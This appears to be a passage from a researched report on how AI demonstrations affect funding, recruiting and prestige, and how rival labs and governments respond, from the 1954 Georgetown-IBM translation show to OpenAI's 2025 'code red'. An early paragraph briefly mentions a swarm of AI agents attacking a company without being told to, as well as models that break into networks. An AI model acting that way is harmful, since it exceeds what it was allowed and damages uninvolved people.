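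American policy in 2026 showed both reactions. On 29 September President Trump met the heads of the largest technology companies at the White House and announced a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the same time, he backed more data centers (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate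 AI* (Terry, 2026). Even the summer's restrictions on Anthropic's models came through export controls, which a government can use to keep an advantage as well as to prevent accidents.

Some critics blame the way labs frame their warnings. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei pairs his fears about AI with a fear that China will develop it first, which is part of his case for helping the United States. An official who accepts both fears has a reason to speed up AI development. Amodei partly concedes the problem, writing that a leading lab can do more to pull others toward safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

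Defenders of openness can reply that rivals and intelligence agencies will discover the abilities anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps legislators and the public uninformed. They can also argue that a model that breaks into networks on command looks like a weapon worth having, while a swarm of agents that attacks a company without being told to is much less attractive, because its owner could be the next victim. After the Hugging Face incident, the chair of the British Parliament's science committee wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). That month the White House, which had the same incident to consider, chose a voluntary accord.

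## Whether demonstrations bring money, talent and prestige

Investors often put money into a lab soon after it shows something impressive, but some had already decided to invest, or did so for other reasons. Letters, emails and court testimony can help establish when they decided and what persuaded them. The earliest well-documented case in AI is a translation program that IBM and Georgetown University showed to reporters and government specialists in New York on 7 January 1954.

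### The translation show of 1954

Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He attended the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a skeptic and left enthusiastic. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), Dostert was convinced that the field had to prove itself in a practical experiment. He chose Russian because US officials were worried about how little they knew of Soviet activities, and he persuaded an acquaintance, Thomas J. Watson of IBM, to collaborate.

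The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. The dictionary listed two English words for the Russian stem *ugl-*, "coal" and "angle", with a code that made the computer check the ending. The ending *-ya* selected "coal" and *-a* selected "angle". Another rule translated the ending as "of" and put it before the noun. The program did not identify nouns, verbs or clauses, and it checked nothing beyond the neighboring word.

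Dostert's team had prepared more than 60 sentences. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes". With a larger dictionary, the same rules could have translated many more such sentences. But for about 20 sentences on law, politics and other subjects, the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for the demonstration. Hutchins points out that reporters mostly quoted these, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The public was therefore most impressed by the sentences that were the weakest evidence of what the method could do.

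The Georgetown-IBM demonstration made the front page of the New York Times. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported that the machine had a 250-word vocabulary but saw "no foreseeable limits" to how many words it could store. The demonstration was more convincing because the operator who typed in the sentences knew no Russian. Hutchins (1994), in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, reprints a second newspaper report, in which Dostert forecast that machines might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three" years. He also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other.

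Hutchins thinks that Dostert probably cared most about attracting research funds, but Georgetown received no official support until June 1956, 29 months after the demonstration. Meanwhile, Soviet researchers had read about the demonstration and started their own project. By early 1956 they had a prototype running on BESM, a recently built Soviet computer, and the prototype's design followed the American one in many respects. People at the time believed that this Soviet interest had prompted the American grant. The money came officially from the National Science Foundation but actually from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Dostert had worked for the CIA's predecessor and was a good friend of its director, Allen Dulles.

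The demonstration may thus have brought Georgetown its money indirectly, by prompting Soviet research whose progress then worried American officials, but neither step is certain. Soviet scientists might have tried machine translation anyway, because they had just finished building a computer and the political thaw after Stalin's death had made such work easier. The best evidence that the demonstration influenced them is the resemblance between the two designs. Dostert's friendship with Dulles could also explain the grant, but not why it took more than two years to arrive.

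Georgetown used the money to hire more than twenty researchers, who studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. The CIA had in effect paid for the goal that Dostert had made believable rather than the method he had shown.

### The backlash

Other translation researchers had disliked the demonstration from the start. They objected to doing research through newspapers, and they wrongly suspected that the Georgetown group's computer had retrieved whole sentences from its memory. That suspicion persisted for years.

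In 1964 the agencies that had funded machine translation set up a committee, ALPAC, under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report of November 1966 printed samples from four recent systems, followed by 12 sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which were easier to read. The committee called early translations of selected text "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects to the comparison because the newer systems were translating general scientific text that nobody had prepared for them, and at least two were still experimental. The 1954 program could handle little besides its own script.

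Even so, ALPAC had better reasons for its verdict. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. An Air Force office that used machine translation took 109 days to deliver a document, largely because people had to correct and produce the text, while outside translators could deliver one in as little as 65 days. The committee would probably have recommended cuts even if Dostert had never invited a reporter. Georgetown's own funding had ended in 1963, before the committee existed.

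ALPAC estimated that the government had spent about $20 million over ten years, though Hutchins estimates that only $12 million to $13 million went to translation research in the United States. After the report, substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. The deadline in Dostert's forecast had passed long before, and critics could compare later work with his polished sentences, which his successors could not match.

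### Two companies without products

In 2012, a public result led to money much more directly. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in labeling photographs. Their program made errors on 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They formed a company with no products and no other employees, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for it. Google won the auction at $44 million (Cade Metz, *Genius Makers*, 2021). Since the company consisted only of the three people and the reputation they had just earned, this is an unusually clear case of a public result bringing money.

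DeepMind's sale to Google is a less clear example. In December 2013 its researchers published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learned to play seven Atari games from the screen images and the score, without being told the rules. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. Google bought the company the next month. Press reports put the price at anywhere from $400 million to more than $600 million.

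DeepMind had been raising money since 2010, before it had results like the Atari games. Facebook reportedly discussed buying it during 2013, so the bidders probably knew about the work before the public did. Google also sent senior researchers to London to examine the company from the inside. The Atari games very likely helped to sell DeepMind, but mostly through private showings to experts who could ask questions. Two rich companies competing for a small number of specialists would have raised the price anyway.

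### What OpenAI showed Microsoft

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made the lab's early funding unusually easy to follow. The documents need careful reading because each side released emails that helped its own case.

OpenAI's founders believed they needed visible results. In February 2016, two months after the launch, Musk wrote that the lab had to achieve something significant within six to nine months "to show that we are for real", according to emails published by OpenAI (2024). Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that a "conventionally significant" result was possible in that time, but that a field-changing one would be riskier and take longer. In July 2017 he listed what the lab had to do to build safe AGI, and put having "the best AI results each year" first.

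The founders' big chance was Dota 2, a video game usually played by two teams of five. OpenAI's bot played a one-on-one version. In July 2017 Musk and Greg Brockman discussed how to reveal it. They had planned to announce that the bot had already beaten the best player, but Musk suggested a match around the game's main tournament, which would be harder to dismiss. On 11 August the bot beat some of the world's best players. Fortune (2017) reported that Musk told his followers the game was "vastly more complex" than chess and Go. He did not mention that the bot had played what Sutskever called "the small 1v1 variant".

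On the night of the Dota match, Musk emailed his co-founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." They negotiated over a for-profit company for six weeks, until the talks broke down over who would control it. The match seems to have affected only the timing of the talks, since the founders had discussed a for-profit structure a month earlier. They had done so partly because preparing the Dota demonstration had shown them how much computing power, and therefore money, they would need.

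Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, congratulated Altman on the win. Windows Central reports that Altman took the opportunity to ask for far more computing power, worth "probably something like $300 million" at Microsoft's list prices. He promised Nadella "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, calculated that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million in extra revenue, and Microsoft declined. OpenAI took the project to Google's cloud instead.

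Further emails, which GeekWire found in court documents, show that the match did little to impress Microsoft's experts. By January 2018 the executive handling the relationship was struggling to find anyone at the company to sponsor a larger deal. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, who later became chief scientist, suspected that the Dota work came from "a need to show how AI can crush humans". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, acknowledged that OpenAI was gaining credibility "very fast" but doubted that its goodwill was worth the price.

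Musk did not stay impressed for long. That same month he told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that in five years the field had seen only two major demonstrations of working systems, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota bot. He wanted "public demonstrations" to be one of the software team's three activities, along with algorithms and safety. Musk left the board within weeks.

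Yet in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The best evidence of its motives is an email that Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates that June. Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried" after looking into the gaps between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this". He later testified that he and Scott had also judged OpenAI's language models more promising than other approaches. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 that February, so its own results probably influenced the decision. But the fear of a competitor was at least as important, much as it seems to have been for Georgetown in 1956. Gates opposed the investment and, in Fortune's account, Nadella recalled him predicting that Microsoft would "burn this billion dollars".

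Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021, the year after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. It announced another $10 billion in January 2023, less than two months after the launch of ChatGPT, but it was already preparing that investment by April 2022. That month, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, noted during 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the investment, so Microsoft was asking for sales rather than another demonstration. ChatGPT's success must have made the deal easier to complete, and it may have improved OpenAI's terms, but the decision was well under way before ChatGPT launched.

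A private demonstration did change Gates's mind. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for strong high school students, without being trained on the questions. He expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months. GeekWire reported that the model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. In his essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, which SHRM reprinted, Gates compares his surprise to first seeing a graphical user interface, in a demonstration that helped set Microsoft's agenda for 15 years.

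Gates had chosen the test himself and could judge the answers, which is probably why he found the result so convincing when a video game had not impressed Microsoft's scientists. But he had left Microsoft's board in 2020, and the company was already preparing its investment when he set the challenge.

### Money for companies with nothing to show

Investors do not always need a demonstration, even in some of the largest recent funding rounds. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The company had no product and had published no results. Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 before releasing anything.

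These investors could judge Sutskever and Murati by their past work. Sutskever had helped win the ImageNet contest and build OpenAI's models, and Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer when it launched ChatGPT. Those successes were still attracting money, but it now went to new companies rather than to the lab that had paid for the work. When a lab features its researchers in public demonstrations, it also advertises them to investors who might back them elsewhere.

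Demonstrations matter more for unknown founders, who have no such record. In March 2025 the Chinese start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, released a video of the program screening résumés and researching property, and the video spread around the world within days. In April Bloomberg reported that the company had raised $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark, at a valuation of about $500 million. The founders already had some backers and a working product, but they probably would not have attracted so much attention so quickly without the video.

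OpenAI's fundraising in the fall of 2026 is a test of what happens to funding when a lab loses a demonstration. At the end of September, the company shelved its flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed internal safety standards. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank went ahead with a third payment of $10 billion on 1 October, bringing its total to $64.6 billion. OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

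This evidence is weaker than it looks. The SoftBank payment was one in a series, and seeking $30 billion does not guarantee raising it. OpenAI also had other products to show at its developer conference that week, including a cheaper model and an agent that keeps working while its user is offline. Still, the episode suggests that losing one launch does not stop funding for a company of OpenAI's size.

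### Share prices

Stock markets should offer cleaner evidence, because prices respond within minutes and researchers can compare many announcements. In an event study, they calculate a share's abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the movement of the whole market.

If the average abnormal return around a set of announcements is well above zero, investors probably considered them good news.

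Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Investment on Firm Value*, studied 62 listed American companies that announced investments in AI between 2015 and 2019. Their shares fell by an average of 1.77% on the day of the announcement. Investors in those years were apparently more worried about the cost than hopeful about the return. But most of these companies were planning to use AI rather than showing what they had built, so the study is better evidence about corporate spending than about demonstrations.

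*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) measured how the share prices of American companies responded to the launch of ChatGPT. The economists ranked the companies by how much of their employees' work a language model might do. After the launch, shares of the most exposed companies earned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than those of the least exposed. That would amount to roughly 4% over two weeks, which is large for the market as a whole. Most of the benefit went to companies that had no part in making ChatGPT.

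Long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). Yields should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that AI would soon make the economy grow much faster, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. One explanation Andrews and Farboodi offer is that investors came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

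None of these studies measures what a lab gains from its own demonstration. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the periods studied, and the publicly traded labs belong to large companies such as Alphabet, whose share prices reflect much besides AI. The best-known market reactions, to Google's Bard in 2023 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, were drops in the share prices of established companies. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, too short a time for a useful study.

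### Recruiting

OpenAI recruited its first team with its launch announcement in December 2015. A few days earlier, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The lab had no results, so it advertised its mission and funding. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion instead of $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook.

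It worked, but OpenAI had to pay its team more. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the team a large counteroffer, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. That was still far less than some of them could earn elsewhere. Brockman's notes from February 2016 record that Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, a researcher OpenAI badly wanted, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. Goodfellow joined OpenAI that spring but soon returned to Google.

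These early hires show that a lab can attract excellent people before it has demonstrated anything, at least if they believe in its purpose and want to work with one another. Musk did not expect this to last. That February, he called for a result good enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". A month earlier, Sutskever had told him that sharing all their research was the right recruitment strategy, at least for a while, even if they might become less open later.

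This shows what the founders believed, but not whether they were right. By January 2018, after the Dota match, Brockman boasted that OpenAI had the most talented team in the field for its size and lost people "pretty much only" over pay. But he was trying to persuade Musk to stay, and the lab had planned its growth before the match. A better test would compare job applications in the weeks before and after a launch, but labs keep these figures private.

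A striking result can also make staff harder to keep, because it shows competitors whom to hire. In June 2025 Altman complained that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta had less to show than OpenAI, and its recent models had disappointed many people. It tried to make up for that with money, and hired a number of researchers. Demonstrations may well help a lab recruit, but a rich enough competitor can offset some of that advantage with higher pay.

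### Prestige

Some demonstrations make little commercial sense apart from the prestige they bring. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, who has studied how governments pursue prestige, argued that France seized territory in the colonial scramble for Africa partly to recover the standing it lost when Prussia defeated it in 1871, even where the land was worth little. In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (2022), she asks whether states might pursue new technologies such as AI for similar reasons, in addition to military and economic ones.

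Prestige depends on what others see and how they rank the competitors. A government that wants prestige has a reason to prefer achievements that are public, easy to understand and ahead of everyone else's, and one that a rival has just embarrassed has a reason to respond with a similar achievement. The Soviet translation project of 1956 would fit this pattern, but the Soviet Union also wanted to read plenty of English-language science.

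AlphaGo's influence on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is also hard to establish. The government published the plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Observers have often linked the two, but a national plan takes longer than two months to write, and China had good economic reasons to want one. At OpenAI, Musk forwarded an article about the plan to his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, commenting that it was "maybe another reason to change course", and Brockman agreed that the lab should eventually become a government project.

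Companies also value prestige, and court documents allow a rough estimate of what it was worth to Microsoft. In 2016 Microsoft wanted OpenAI to use its cloud. An internal presentation mentioned "thought leadership" and a "halo effect", and the company offered $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI helped promote its products. Microsoft dropped the promotional terms after Musk wrote that they made him feel nauseous. It was evidently willing to give up about $50 million at list prices, more than the computing would have cost it, largely for the association with a famous lab. A year later Zander still expected a "pop" from working with Altman and Musk, but at $300 million he was not prepared to "take a complete bath" for it.

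## Whether rivals change course after a demonstration

A lab that releases a model soon after a competitor's launch may have hurried, or it may have finished the model weeks earlier and kept to its schedule. We can tell which only if we know what the lab was planning before the launch. It also matters how quickly any change came and what else could have caused it. Evidence of earlier plans is thin for the Soviet translation project that followed the 1954 demonstration, but better for four recent cases: China's national AI plan after AlphaGo, Google's Bard after ChatGPT, the American reaction to DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after Google's Gemini 3.

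### AlphaGo and China's plan

AlphaGo's 3-0 win over Ke Jie in May 2017 came too late to prompt the national AI plan that China's government issued that July. The science minister, Wan Gang, had told reporters on 11 March that officials were already drafting it. The authorities also stopped Chinese media from streaming the match live, which makes it less likely that the match rallied the country behind AI.

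The win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 is a better candidate, because it left officials 16 months to respond. The New York Times reported in 2017 that two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI had compared the match to Sputnik. But China's cabinet, the State Council, had already listed AI among 11 priorities in its "Internet Plus" program in July 2015, before AlphaGo had played a professional. In May 2016, four government agencies issued a three-year plan for AI. They had probably started work on it before the match, since agencies rarely agree on such a document in eight or nine weeks. The White House published a research strategy for AI in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials another reason to write their own.

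AlphaGo may still have helped turn AI from one item in a digital program into the subject of a national plan. The professors' comparison supports this, but without the internal drafts, nobody can say how many months the match sped up the plan or how much money it added.

South Korea's response was much faster. On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, the government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. But two days is too short to design such a program, and officials had reportedly been preparing the research institute at its center before the match and brought the announcement forward.

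### Google after ChatGPT

Google already had a chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had introduced the underlying language model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and had let small numbers of people try a limited version since August 2022. According to CNBC, employees asked at a company meeting that December whether Google had missed an opportunity, and executives answered that the company had similar technology but would suffer more than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers.

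About a week later, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had disrupted the work of many groups, and Google was moving people from research and other departments to build AI products. Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself, though others might have used the phrase.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release and one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Investors were also comparing Microsoft's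 event with a less impressive one that Google held in Paris that morning, so the mistake may not explain the whole fall. Google employees called the launch "rushed" and "botched" on an internal forum, according to CNBC. The public could not start using Bard until 21 March.

It is less clear how much ChatGPT sped up Bard. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as recalling that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Bard opened to the public less than four months after ChatGPT, so this could mean that Google hardly hurried. But Pichai was speaking almost three years later, and because Google came second, he had an obvious reason to say that it had been nearly ready. Comments that Google's executives made to their staff in December 2022 suggest that they had been in no rush.

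The changes to Google's organization lasted longer. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, after running them separately for nine years. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined group, which launched the first Gemini models that December. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had stepped back in 2019, returned full-time. Gemini continued an existing line of research, since Google had trained large language models for years. But merging two laboratories is a bigger change than launching a product early, and Google had not done it when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. By 2023, however, tens of millions of people were asking a competitor's chatbot questions they might otherwise have typed into Google.

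### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The cost that later alarmed investors, about $5.6 million for the final training run of the underlying model, had been public since December. The stock market reacted only on 27 January, after DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day on fears that labs would need fewer of its chips, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value.

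Big buyers of AI chips kept increasing their spending after DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's share price fell. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet announced capital spending of $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before. They must have prepared most of these budgets before R1 came out, but they had time to cut them and didn't. This supports the view that plans for computing power determine the pace of competition, at least over a few weeks.

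On 27 January, Altman called R1 impressive and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a reasoning model called o3-mini four days later, but Altman had said in December that it would come out around the end of January, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to R1. The full o3 model, which he had said would follow shortly after o3-mini, did not appear until April. OpenAI may have brought other products forward, but it didn't release either of these two early.

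R1 led OpenAI to show users more of its models' reasoning. DeepSeek's model displayed its reasoning as it worked, whereas OpenAI showed only a brief summary. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, a user asked Altman whether OpenAI would show more. He said it would, and gave "credit to R1 for updating us". OpenAI made the change within a week. In the same Q&A, Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though changing this was not its highest priority. That August, the company released two language models that anyone could download, its first since GPT-2. R1 probably contributed to that decision, but Meta and Alibaba had also been winning over developers with open models.

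American officials reacted quickly in public. On 27 January President Trump called DeepSeek's success "a wake-up call" for the country's industries. But four days earlier he had ordered his staff to write the AI plan that the White House published in July. The measures that certainly responded to DeepSeek were much narrower. Texas, for example, banned the app from state government devices on 31 January. In April the federal government began requiring a license for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Biden administration officials had already considered that restriction, and the Trump administration relaxed it within months.

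### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, and on 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Journalists soon obtained the memo's main points, which makes this the best-documented of the four cases.

Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable, better at adapting to each user and able to answer a wider range of questions. To free up people for this, he delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) notes that these projects were not canceled. Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race* adds that the people responsible for improving ChatGPT were to hold a daily call,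 and that Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also told teams to pause work on the video app Sora and on AGI. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI expected the code red to last eight weeks.

OpenAI reportedly also moved up the release of GPT-5.2, though this is harder to establish. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) quotes Tom Warren of The Verge as having heard that OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December, but that "the pressure from competitors has moved the release forward" to 9 December. The model came out on 11 December. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, writes that some employees had reportedly asked for a later date.

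But on the day of the launch, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had been working on GPT-5.2 "for many months", and that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) points out that customers such as Notion and Zoom had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before Altman sent the memo. *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI's executives also said it would be incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3.

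Warren's and Simo's accounts conflict less than they appear to. Warren reported that GPT-5.2 was ready for release, in a passage quoted in Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*. He never claimed that OpenAI had built a model in ten days. Simo was almost certainly right that the memo did not determine the release week, because Goldman reports that Altman told staff in the memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week. OpenAI had therefore more or less chosen the date by 1 December. But it could have chosen it during the 13 days after Google launched Gemini 3, in which case that launch would have moved the date even though the memo did not.

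Only the executives' broader denial contradicts Warren, and both accounts have weaknesses. Warren relied on unnamed sources. The executives were facing lawsuits and criticism over claims that OpenAI rushed its models to market, so they had a strong reason to deny hurrying this one. It seems most likely that OpenAI had a nearly or completely finished model and released it a little sooner because of Gemini 3. The shift must have been small, since only 20 days of December remained after the release.

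Hall also observes that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 less than a month after that. The shorter gap is weaker evidence of hurry than it seems. Simo told reporters that OpenAI works on several models at once, so the time between two releases does not show how long either model took to build.

The delays to other projects were short too. OpenAI announced a health service on 7 January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*), although this may not have been the health agent that Altman had postponed. On 16 January the company said it was starting to test advertisements in ChatGPT (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Both announcements came before the eight weeks were over. Not every delay that winter was due to the code red. OpenAI had promised an "adult mode" for December and put it off until early 2026, but Simo said this was because the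 company was still working out how to identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

### How much of the alarm was about Gemini 3

OpenAI was already worried before Google's launch. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" and warned staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Kahn and colleagues cite web traffic estimates that visits to ChatGPT fell to 5.84 billion in November, only its second monthly decline of the year, while visits to Gemini rose 14% to 1.35 billion. They also cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of the business market had dropped to 27%, against 40% for Anthropic. OpenAI disputes those figures and notes that Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Anthropic had also released a strong new model, Claude Opus 4.5, a week before the memo.

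Altman's priorities also suggest that he feared losing users more than losing on benchmarks. Google had advertised Gemini 3's results in mathematics, programming and reasoning. Making ChatGPT faster and more personal would do little to beat those results, but it might persuade people not to switch.

On the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 "has had less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after 'code red' push to counter Google's Gemini 3* (2025). He had an incentive to play down any loss of users on launch day. In February 2026 he told employees that ChatGPT was "back to" growing by more than 10% a month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth* (2026). This implies that growth had slowed and then recovered, but we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the code red.

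Altman doesn't regard such false alarms as mistakes. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, an interview with Kantrowitz, he compared a competitor's advance to a pandemic, in which early action is worth much more than later action. He described code reds as "relatively low stakes" and said OpenAI had declared one over DeepSeek too. He said both competitors had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products. He expects to declare one or two code reds a year "for a long time", according to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'*. If he is right about early action, a lab should respond to many demonstrations that turn out to do it little harm. His staff would then spend a good part of each year responding to competitors, even if none posed a serious threat.

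### Lost customers in 2026

OpenAI made a more lasting change the following spring, though no single demonstration caused it. In March 2026 Simo told employees that the company was pausing its "side quests" to concentrate on programming and business customers. Quartz reported that she called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call". According to The Decoder, the immediate cause was the success of Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. Simo said OpenAI was acting very much as if it were under a code red.

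That month OpenAI also announced that it would shut down Sora, which had gone viral after its launch the previous September. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) gives reasons that have little to do with Anthropic: video used a lot of scarce computing power and made no profit, and OpenAI was considering going public.

Google was losing the same customers. By April 2026 it was trying to unite some of its scattered programming projects, according to Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026). It also set up a special team for this, then reorganized the team within months because Google was still behind, according to Woo's *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team*. Both companies shifted to programming after businesses had been choosing Anthropic's products for many months. Such sales figures are harder to dismiss than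 a launch event, and they give a company more reason to cancel a project.

The Information reported that Altman told staff the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI therefore may not have been imitating Anthropic, although the release resembled Anthropic's decision in April to give only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview.

### A demonstration that rivals let pass

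Famous cases make rivals seem to respond more often than they do, because many of those cases are famous for the response. On 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT's release, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy. The board game requires both language and strategy, because players negotiate alliances in conversation and often betray each other. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

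There is no public sign that any rival moved staff or changed a release date because of Cicero. DeepMind published a paper on Diplomacy two weeks later, but journal review takes months, so its researchers must have done the work earlier. ChatGPT may have distracted other labs, and some could have studied Cicero privately. Still, Cicero did not threaten a competitor's revenue, whereas ChatGPT threatened Google's most profitable business. That difference probably mattered more than which system was the greater technical achievement. But a threat to revenue can't be the only reason labs respond to each other, since they also respond to each other's results in mathematics, where little money is at stake.

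### Dates, staff and programs

The four cases line up as follows, with the times counted from the demonstration.

| Demonstration | What was already under way | What changed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | AI was a priority in China's 2015 digital program | China issued two plans devoted to AI | 2 and 16 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google had a chatbot in limited testing | Google moved staff, then announced Bard | 3 and 10 weeks |
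| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | OpenAI had scheduled o3-mini for the end of January | OpenAI showed users more of its models' reasoning | 17 days |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for months | OpenAI moved staff, and probably released GPT-5.2 early | 13 and 23 days |

The evidence is strongest for staff reassignments. Google and OpenAI both reassigned people within about three weeks of a rival's demonstration, and Simo confirmed that ChatGPT had received more resources but denied that GPT-5.2 was a reaction to Google. Labs probably also move release dates, by days or weeks when a model is nearly finished and perhaps by months in the case of Bard. They can also act before a rival has shown anything. In May 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which Google had announced long in advance.

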